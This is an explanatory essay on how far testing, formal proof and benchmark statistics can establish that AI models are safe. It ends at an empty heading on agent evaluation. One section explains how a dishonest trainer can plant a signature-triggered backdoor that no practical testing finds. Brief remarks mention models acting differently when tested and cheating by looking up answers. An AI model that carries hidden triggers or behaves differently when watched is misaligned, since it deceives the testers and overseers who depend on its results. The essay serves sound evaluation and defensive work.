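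That 94% applies to problems that researchers proposed and voted for with these tools in mind. The networks vary enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | The advice meets a rule throughout a range of flight situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
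| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

The last row has a large parameter count, but parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. Whatever the network's size, the tool has far less to prove when the property lets only one pixel value change than when it lets all of them change.

The vision transformers are more relevant here, because language models are transformers too. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, because transformers are hard to verify. They classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Even conventional image networks trained to be easy to verify can't be fully verified. On one set of 10,000 small images, the best of these networks labelled 83.5% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% as safe from small changes. It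 ran out of time on another 6.6%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

A proof can also be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that proof-producing software makes errors, and the competition's results support this. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. Rounding is another source of error, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, which real computers don't use. Littlewood and Strigini thought better techniques could greatly reduce such errors. A deeper problem, in their view, is that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that description may not match reality.

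### Two obstacles for language models

Scale is the more obvious obstacle. A leading language model has many billions of parameters, at least a hundred thousand times more than the transformers in the competition. A user can also type any sequence of words, and there are far more of those than there are versions of one image with slightly altered pixels.

The other obstacle is that nobody has a formal specification of harm, and faster computers would not change that. The requirement that a label must not change is easy to write as an inequality. The requirement that a model must not help anyone make a chemical weapon is hard to formalise, because the same paragraph about handling a toxic compound can protect a laboratory worker or help a poisoner. People already disagree about concepts such as stereotyping when they design ordinary tests, but human graders can use judgement in difficult cases,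 whereas a proof requires a definition that leaves nothing to judgement.

The competition's sentence classifier shows how far researchers have got in applying proof to language. One version is meant to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. For each example sentence, the designers generated rewordings that kept its meaning, converted them all into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the rewordings. The tools had to prove that every point in the box gets the right label.

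Such a proof is useful, but it covers less than it seems to. A new rewording might fall outside the box, and many points inside it probably correspond to no sentence at all. The proof covers only the small classifier, not the larger model that turns sentences into numbers or the chatbot that composes the reply. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models, which seems more realistic than verifying the larger models themselves.

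### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof much further, through a family of approaches with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a proven upper limit on the chance of a certain kind of accident.

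Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems should meet safety standards at least as strict as the high standards society already sets for critical infrastructure, because these systems may soon be at least as critical. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in safety. They also argue that systems with safety guarantees could remain competitive with systems that lack them.

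Critics concentrate on the world model. They argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even a prover with perfect rules would need accurate data about the starting conditions. One set of problems in the competition shows this on a small scale. It asks for a proof that a controller keeps a small drone stable. To make the task manageable, the designers replaced the drone's physics with a neural network trained to imitate it, so the proof applies to the network rather than to the real drone.

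Some proposals would require a formal model of living things, which are less well understood than drones. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compared these proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours using AI to write formally verified software, but says that this is no substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks that anyone who built such software instead of generally capable AI could not compete, which directly contradicts Dalrymple and colleagues.

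Supporters concede that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of how hard they are. But they argue that AI systems are getting better at mathematics, which should make proofs easier to produce, and that stronger adversaries will make proofs more necessary. The first argument is plausible, especially now that an AI-written verifier has come second in the competition. But a system that is good at proving theorems still needs an accurate description of the world, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't make that description more accurate. The proposal looks strongest for narrow systems in well-understood surroundings, such as a pump controller, and weakest for a general-purpose assistant.

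### What a run without failures shows

Without a proof, testers have to rely on samples. Suppose a model has some fixed chance p of failing on each use, and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

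For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run of n trials would happen less than 5% of the time. The rule applies only when the tester has seen no failures. (For a score such as 62%, testers use ordinary standard errors.)

The table applies the rule to a service with 100 million uses a day, a round number chosen for illustration.

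| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day that the result does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 |

So 10,000 clean trials, which would be a large safety test, are compatible with up to 30,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the test doesn't establish that. A bound of 30,000 a day may be good enough if the failure is a wrong refund date, but it clearly isn't if the failure is a usable recipe for a nerve agent.

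Three hundred million trials is three days of traffic for this imaginary service, so a large developer could conceivably run them. Checking the answers would be harder. An automatic grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would leave 30,000 answers for people to read. A grader that missed a real failure would undermine the result.

A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. But developers usually fix the fault that caused the failure, and the result is a new system with no test history. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be another long run without failures.

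### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose permitted probability of failure during a ten-hour mission is one in a billion. A system exactly at that limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies because such systems are expensive.

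They also asked whether a tester could find bugs, fix them and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayes' rule. They calculated what an observer with no prior opinion about a program's reliability should believe after watching it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000.

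If we count uses instead of hours, 10,000 trials without a failure would give an even chance that the next 10,000 uses will also occur without a failure. At 100 million uses a day, those next 10,000 uses take less than nine seconds.

An observer with good reasons for confidence could claim more, but the claim would then rest mostly on those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, somebody who claims a typical time to failure of a million hours after testing for a thousand must have more or less believed that figure before testing began. A good track record adds little. If a developer's methods have succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe releases, that chance is 6/7, or about 86%, assuming the sixth model resembles the first five.

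The rule of three also shows how much testing driverless cars would need. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

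Those figures assume that nobody dies. If the cars do cause deaths at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times more common, so a few million miles would be enough to study them. Similarly, the developer of a language model can measure common, minor errors well before release, but cannot measure the rarest failures, which may be the worst ones, by simple counting.

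### Where the assumptions fail

All of these calculations rest on assumptions that are reasonable for a car on ordinary roads and doubtful for an AI model.

Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs a program will receive, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A developer's best available sample is probably the prompts in an earlier model's records, used with its users' permission. But people use a more capable model for new things. If the new model can run a company's accounts and the old one couldn't, the old records contain no examples of that use. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

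The trials have to be independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios and produces 10,000 prompts by changing names and wording. If the model handles every version of a scenario the same way, the tester has only 100 independent trials. The upper bound is then 3 in 100, a hundred times higher than it would be with 10,000 independent trials.

A statistical guarantee from testing holds only while the system stays the same. A developer may update the model, and a customer may give it new instructions or connect it to a new tool. Strictly speaking, testing must start again after each change. In practice, a small change to the instructions probably leaves most of the evidence intact, but nobody can reliably tell which changes are small. Engineers can test a bridge beyond its expected load and assume that lighter loads are safe. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this does not work for software,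 because its failures come from particular combinations of events and do not build up gradually under stress.

Finally, the rule of three applies only if failures occur by chance and nobody is looking for them. If one prompt in 100 million produces dangerous instructions, an ordinary user will almost certainly never type it, but an attacker can search for it, use it repeatedly and publish it. The failure rate on ordinary prompts then has little to do with how often the model does harm.

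### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Counting failures treats a query that nearly produced a harmful answer the same as one that came nowhere near. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the near misses. A language model generates text partly at random, so the same query might produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it for a specific harmful answer without running a million attempts, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each word of that answer, given the words before it.

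The next step is to see how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the sample grows. Suppose, in an invented and simplified example, that none of 10,000 test queries produces a failure. For 100 of the queries, the chance of a failure is above one in a billion. For ten, it is above one in 10 million, and for one, it is above one in 100,000. Queries that are ten times rarer are therefore about a hundred times more likely to produce a failure. If this pattern continues, the worst query in 100,000 will have a chance of about one in 1,000, and the worst in a million about one in ten. The developer should then expect a failure within a few million uses, even though the test produced none.

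Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger samples and found that the method could predict whether behaviours such as help with dangerous chemistry would appear in up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This covers much more of what developers worry about than an earlier method by Wu and Hilton, which forecast only whether a model would produce one particular token (a word or part of a word). Extending a test of 10,000 queries a thousandfold still gives only 10 million, about two and a half hours of use at 100 million queries a day. Forecasting further would mean assuming that the pattern holds beyond the range they checked.

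Like simple counting, the method assumes that future queries come from the same population as the test queries and that nobody is searching for the worst ones. It also assumes that the trend among the worst test queries continues among still rarer ones. A failure with a separate cause, triggered by something that appears in no test query, would not show up in the trend.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

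Someone who trains a model can create this kind of failure on purpose by adding a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any machine-learning model so that no practical amount of input-output testing will find it.

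Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives whatever output the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. To find a triggering input, a tester would have to forge a signature, and the security of much of the internet depends on the assumption that nobody can do this in a feasible amount of time.

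Suppose a tester runs 300 million trials on a model with a backdoor and sees no failures. The rule of three still gives a correct bound on the failure rate in ordinary use, because ordinary users will practically never trigger the backdoor, but the attacker can trigger it every time.

Formal verification covers every input, but a verifier would most likely run out of time here. To find a triggering input, it would have to forge a signature, and it cannot prove that none exists because the attacker can make one. The competition already includes networks that encode logic puzzles, which shows that hard problems of other kinds can be written as verification problems.

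An inspector who can read the model's parameters might notice the part that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain learning algorithms that start from randomly chosen features, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the parameters and all the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

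The theorem requires a dishonest trainer, and the result for a fully visible model covers only particular algorithms, so it is not evidence that ordinary language models contain undetectable backdoors. It matters most to people who download a model from a stranger or pay another company to train one. They need evidence about who trained the model and how, including where the random numbers came from, because testing the finished model cannot provide that evidence.

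## Evidence from fixed sets of test questions

Many of the numbers in a model's launch announcement come from benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A computer can run a benchmark without human help, so testers can easily repeat it on every new model. Benchmark error rates are also easier to estimate than the rates of rare failures, because a model that gets a fifth of its questions wrong produces many failures to count.

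### From question to score

GPQA-Diamond, a widely used benchmark, has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For each question, a program adds instructions (perhaps to reason step by step and finish with one letter) and sends the result to the model, which generates an answer with some randomness. The program then finds the final letter, compares it with the answer key and records 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. The score is the average of the 198 marks.

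The tester makes choices at every step, and many of them change the score. In a July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record, among other things, how much reasoning the model may do before it answers and which company's servers run it. Some providers compress a model's parameters to save computing power, so the same model can have noticeably different abilities on different providers' servers. The network also suggests a small trial run first, to check whether the results roughly match the developer's published scores.

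Another setting, called temperature, controls how random the answers are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero to get a steadier score, because this can change what is being measured. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly varies across questions, spread evenly between one third and one. On average it gets two thirds right. At zero temperature it always gives its likelier answer, which is correct for the three quarters of questions where its chance was above one half. The score rises from 67% to 75% although the model has not changed. Zero temperature also doesn't remove all the randomness, according to the International Network, because a provider's computers process requests in batches, which can slightly alter the answers.

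If the model answers each question several times, the tester also has to decide how to combine the attempts. Take a question that a model gets right 60% of the time, and let it try five times:

| Scoring rule | Expected score on this question |
|---|---|
| Average of the five attempts | 60% |
| At least one attempt is right | 99% |
| Most attempts are right | 68% |
| All five attempts are right | 8% |

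All four figures describe the same behaviour. The "at least one" rule fits the case of a hacker who can try an attack repeatedly and see when it works. The "all five" rule is closer to what a hospital would want from a dosage calculator. If a report gives only "the score", readers have to guess which rule the tester used.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Suppose a model scores about 80% on the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. The score could describe how well the model does on these questions, or on all the questions of this kind that somebody might have written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The US testing centre and another part of NIST published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. The best estimate of both accuracies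 is 80%, but they need different error bars.

For generalized accuracy, the tester treats the 198 questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If each question has one attempt, the standard error is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±5.6 points, so the model's generalized accuracy probably lies between 74% and 86%.

That interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and the only source of error is the model's own inconsistency. How much narrower the interval becomes depends on how inconsistent the model is. A model that always gets 139 of the questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 39 also has an expected score of 80%.

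| Attempts per question | 95% interval, benchmark accuracy | 95% interval, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±5.6 points |
| 10 | ±1.0 | ±4.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.6 |

With unlimited attempts, the tester would know the score on these questions exactly and would still be unsure by 4.6 points about similar ones. Only more questions can reduce that. (With a single attempt per question she couldn't actually calculate the ±3.1, because one right answer doesn't show whether the model knew it or got lucky.)

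NIST lets evaluators choose which accuracy to report and asks only that they state which one it is. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a developer checking whether an update made the model worse on a standard set of questions. Before a release, generalized accuracy is usually the one that matters, because few people care about these 198 questions for their own sake.

Nobody drew the GPQA questions at random from a list of all possible science questions, and Miller calls the larger population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". The confidence interval therefore covers questions the same people might have written in the same way, but not chemistry as a working chemist encounters it.

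### The mixed model, term by term

The calculations so far use only one model's average. Keller and colleagues also try a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which analyses every model's answer to every question together. Other sciences have used GLMMs for a long time, but AI evaluators rarely do. In a simple form that suits a benchmark, the equations are:

Yᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢⱼ)

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = α + βᵢ − dⱼ

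dⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

- Yᵢⱼ is the mark that model i gets on question j, either 1 or 0. "Bernoulli" means that the mark behaves like the toss of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability pᵢⱼ.
- log(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so the effects on the right-hand side can simply be added together.
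- α is the log-odds for a baseline model on a question of average difficulty.
- βᵢ is how much better or worse model i is than the baseline. Statisticians call it a fixed effect, because the tester wants to know about these particular models.
- dⱼ is the difficulty of question j. It is a random effect, which means that the tester treats the questions as draws from a population whose difficulties follow a bell curve.
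- σ² is the variance of that bell curve, so it describes how much the difficulty varies from question to question.

Suppose α is 1.0 and βᵢ is 0.4. On a question of average difficulty, the log-odds are 1.4 and the model has an 80% chance of being right. On a hard question with d = 2, the log-odds fall to −0.6 and the chance falls to 35%. On an easy question with d = −1, the chance is 92%. Generalized accuracy is the average chance over the bell curve. If σ is 2, it is about 70%, well below the 80% for a question of average difficulty, because hard questions lower this model's chance more than easy ones raise it.

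The tester chooses which effects to treat as random, which determines how far the conclusion generalizes. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) applies a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) to several language models' answers to yes/no questions about 200 research papers. It treats the papers as random and the questions as fixed, so the result can extend to other papers but not to other questions. It finds no significant difference between the baseline model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and four others.

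### Twenty-two models on three benchmarks

Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on the answers of 22 leading models to GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general-knowledge questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, shows that on GPQA-Diamond the methods gave nearly the same accuracy for each model but very different intervals. For generalized accuracy, the interval was widest with the simple average and one standard error, narrower with averaging over repeated attempts, and narrowest with the GLMM. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its model beat a rival on GPQA-Diamond without having good evidence that it would win on new, similar questions.

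A GLMM can give extra precision but needs more assumptions, such as that question difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST claims the extra precision only for GLMMs that are "well specified". The method offers some ways to check its assumptions, and these checks can also reveal problems in the benchmark.

It also estimates the difficulty of each question. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide, since questions labelled "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert" all had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. Perhaps people and models struggle with different things, or perhaps the writers misjudged what people find hard. Either way, a developer shouldn't read success on "expert" questions as a sign that the model has reached the level of an expert.

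The analysis of BIG-Bench Hard separates how much models' results vary when they answer the same question repeatedly from how much they vary between questions. An average score hides both. In one task, Penguins in a Table, models answer word problems about small tables of data. In another, Formal Fallacies, they decide whether an argument is logically valid. A set of the models averaged roughly 83% on both tasks. Their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the penguin task than on the fallacy task, but their results differed more between questions. A developer could probably list the penguin questions that cause trouble and work on them. It is harder to fix a model that judges the same argument correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another, and a user can't know which judgment they will get.

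Difficulty estimates also show when a benchmark has stopped being useful. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a related method from educational testing, to questions about biology with both beneficial and dangerous uses. They found that many of the tasks no longer distinguished between models. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that experts think are relevant to real risks, so an average over all the tasks would have understated it.

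### Comparing two models

A developer usually wants to know whether a new model is better than an old one or a competitor's. Suppose model A gets 158 of the 198 questions right and model B gets 170, a difference of 6 percentage points. If the tester treats the scores as unrelated and combines their standard errors as in an uncertainty budget, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 13 points, so B might be no better than A.

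But both models answered the same questions, and comparing them question by question uses more of the information:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 150 | 8 |
| A wrong | 20 | 20 |

The models scored the same on 170 questions. All the evidence of a difference comes from the other 28, and B did better on 20 of those. The standard error of the paired difference is about 2.6 points instead of 3.8, and the interval narrows to between 1 and 11 points, so B is probably better. This reduction in variance requires no extra questions, and Miller calls it "free". It works as long as the models tend to find the same questions hard, which even unrelated models usually do.

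A tester can use the same approach to check in advance whether a benchmark is large enough. If two models disagree on about 14% of questions, as here, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points requires about 1,200 questions, more than GPQA-Diamond has.

Miller gives an example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a coding test and 2.7 on a multilingual mathematics test. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, although it is the smallest of the three, because MATH has 5,000 questions and the coding test has 164.

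The multilingual test's 2,500 questions are 250 problems that each appear in several languages. A model that misunderstands a problem in French will probably misunderstand it in German too. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which treats related questions as a group and widens the interval more when results within a group agree more closely. With real results from Anthropic's models, this made the standard error on the multilingual test 1.9 times as large. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the standard error became three times as large, so the test is about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

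Comparing many models also makes false differences more likely. With 22 models there are 231 possible pairs, so even if all the models were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% significance level would produce about 12 "differences" on average. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrected its main results for this using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those a study reports. Leaderboards that rank dozens of models to a tenth of a point generally have no such correction.

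### When the answer key is wrong

All of these formulas assume that a mark of 0 means a wrong answer. Recent audits of three respected benchmarks suggest that this is often untrue.

In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests decide whether each fix works. OpenAI examined 138 of the problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Because of how OpenAI chose these problems, that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it means that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, have faulty tests. A model that fixed every bug correctly could still be marked wrong on many of those. Above some point, a higher score might even suggest that the model has seen the original programmers' solutions, since that is one way to pass a faulty test.

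OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type, are broken. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key may not change the ranking of models if they lower every score equally, but they matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong. Those questions would account for a small part of the failures of a model that scores 60%, but could account for nearly all the failures of a model that scores 94%. Comparing that model with one that scores 95% would then mostly show which of the two happens to give the same wrong answers as the key.

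NIST suggests using the difficulty estimates from a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) to find problematic questions. A reviewer still has to decide whether each unusually hard question is faulty or just difficult. If 22 models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, for example, the reviewer should check the key.

### Contamination and withheld questions

OpenAI's audit also found that the training data of leading models included some SWE-bench Verified problems. This is called contamination. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which can include public benchmarks, often with their answers. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers it couldn't have worked out. Adding questions can narrow the error bars but doesn't remove this bias, because every contaminated question pushes the score upward. A model can also gain an advantage from familiarity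 with a benchmark's format, even if the questions weren't in its training data.

The obvious remedy is to withhold the questions, the answers or both. According to NIST (2026), its shared test for developers, the AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), uses unpublished data that outside organizations submit with a task to perform on it. NIST publishes each named model's score with a measure of uncertainty. It protects the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a legal category for sensitive government material. A hospital or a defence contractor could therefore learn how leading models perform on its data without sharing that data with anyone but NIST.

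AITE is still very small. It opened with three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests over four phases but has set no dates. The pace will depend on NIST's capacity and on how many organizations take part.

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with the US testing centre, is another withheld set. Experts wrote its 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Many earlier tests used openly harmful requests, but DualChem uses ambiguous questions, such as one about a synthesis that could lead to a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones.

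Scale found no tendency for models to refuse more often when they rated a question as high in risk and low in benefit. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was also differed considerably from the experts'. With 600 independent questions, the top accuracy of about 67% would have a confidence interval of roughly ±4 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between two of the leading models would mean little without a paired comparison.

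Secrecy makes these results hard to check. Only Scale and the government can audit DualChem, whereas anyone can repeat OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. If a model gets a third of the questions wrong, an outsider can't tell whether it made mistakes in chemistry or whether some of the answer keys are faulty. Review by doctoral-level chemists is reassuring but doesn't rule out faulty keys, since FrontierMath had them even though its problems came from expert mathematicians. Critics of a finding about refusals also can't read the questions to judge whether refusing would have been sensible.

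A withheld benchmark is still better than a public one for a subject this sensitive, because publishing 600 questions about dual-use chemistry with correct answers could make misuse easier. But test developers could let independent chemists examine the set in confidence, publish a few harmless examples and report how many errors the reviewers found. Testers also need an agreement with the model's developer about what happens to private questions, since the developer may receive a copy each time they are sent to a model on its servers.

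### When a model marks the answers

A program can check a multiple-choice answer or run a software test, but it can't easily judge a paragraph about laboratory safety. Testers often have another language model grade such answers using a marking scheme. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) treats running statistical tests on these raw marks as the most dangerous common mistake in small AI evaluations, and describes a case where a correction stopped a false finding from reaching peer review.

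Marking errors are easy to miss, as an invented example shows. Models A and B both answer 60% of 5,000 questions correctly. The grader accepts every right answer, but also accepts 5% of A's wrong answers and 20% of B's, because B writes long, confident explanations. The reported scores are 62% for A and 68% for B. The 95% interval for the difference is about ±1.9 points, so B's lead looks conclusive, but it comes entirely from marking errors. Using twice as many questions would narrow the interval and make the lead look even more conclusive.

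The remedy is to have people mark some of the same answers. Suppose experts mark 200 of B's answers, chosen at random, and find that the grader was too generous by 8 points on average. The tester subtracts 8 from 68 and gets 60%, which is correct. She has to include the uncertainty of the correction:

| Method | Estimate for B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 5,000 answers | 68% | ±1.3 points |
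| Experts alone, 200 answers | 60% | ±6.8 |
| Grader, corrected with the experts' 200 marks | 60% | ±4.0 |

The corrected figure is less precise than the raw one, but it is unbiased, and it is more precise than an estimate from the experts' grades alone. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, a technique the International Network recommends. The network also suggests using several graders or marking schemes and measuring how often they agree. Agreement alone is weaker evidence, since two graders may well both score long answers too highly.

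The sample has to include answers from every model in the comparison. In this example, checking A's answers alone would have shown a bias of only 2 points, and subtracting 2 points from both scores would have left B's false lead of 6 points unchanged. The experts can be wrong too, especially on questions at the edge of their field, so it helps to have two of them mark some of the same answers.

### Official practices, and an objection from Princeton

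NIST has tried to collect good practices in one document, NIST AI 800-2, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The January 2026 draft sets out voluntary practices for defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March. It doesn't appear to have issued a final version, and the International Network's guide still cited the draft in July.

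The two documents overlap heavily because the network built on NIST's draft. Much of the network's advice is about keeping a record, which others could check, of the exact model version, the provider, the prompts, the code and the full text of every answer. The network also advises evaluators to read the answers, particularly the failures, because an average score won't show that a model misread the instructions or declined to reply. Reading the answers can also expose cheating, such as a model looking them up online.

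A tester who adjusts a prompt until the score goes up should report the score on different questions, because the score on the original ones partly reflects the tuning. The network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score, with a handful set aside for early experiments. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so this would leave about 50 for the final score. At 80% correct, the interval would grow from ±5.6 to about ±11 points. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and with a small benchmark it would probably be better to tune on a different set of similar questions and keep all 198 for the score.

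Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticises what the draft measures, arguing that average accuracy hides unreliable behaviour. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) that succeeds 70% of the time may always fail on the same tasks, which its owner can then avoid giving it, or it may fail on different tasks each time, so that no task is safe to give it. Average accuracy also counts deleting a customer database as no worse than returning a table in the wrong format.

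The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They gave the models each task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced faults such as failed connections and asked the models how confident they were. The models often coped well with the faults, but a harmless change of wording could make them fail, and most models' stated confidence didn't predict which tasks they would get wrong. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly.

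The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used few benchmarks, so the trend may not hold for newer models. Part of the apparent unreliability came from the tests themselves. Some of the grading in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, was wrong, so an agent that was confident and correct could look overconfident. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, nearly every agent became better at predicting its own failures. Still, their main request is hard to dispute and takes little extra work: testers should run each task several times and publish the variation. The penguin and fallacy results in NIST's report support it.

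The Princeton comment also recommends that evaluators specify which uses their claims apply to. An agent with 90% accuracy might work well as an assistant to someone who checks its output but poorly as that person's replacement. NIST similarly warns in its *FAQs* that results on the tasks in its own programme, AITE, should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, at least until the programme has many more tasks.

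A careful tester could report that this version of model B scored 6 points higher than this version of model A on GPQA-Diamond, with a 95% interval of 1 to 11 points, when both were given the same prompt, one attempt per question and no tools. A buyer choosing between the two for similar questions could reasonably use that result. A pharmaceutical company that wants model B to plan experiments would need to know whether it can keep track of results, use the laboratory's software and recover from a mistake several days into the work, abilities that multiple-choice questions don't require.

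## Evidence from agents working in simulated environments

To find out whether a model can use software, keep track of its results and recover from mistakes, testers have to watch it work. They put it in a closed computer environment, connect it to tools and give it a task that might take a person a few minutes to several days.

### How a run works

A program called a scaffold sits between the model and the environment. It sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model writes some reasoning and a command, the scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write its next command. The loop repeats until the model finishes the task, stops without finishing or uses up its budget. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes.

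A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) therefore had the model summarise the earlier part of its work whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. This let the model continue for millions of tokens, though it might lose details the summary left out.

In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a hidden string of characters in a deliberately vulnerable system, and a program checks the string. A cyber range imitates a whole network, and the model gets credit for each milestone on the way to the goal.

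### Why failure proves less than success

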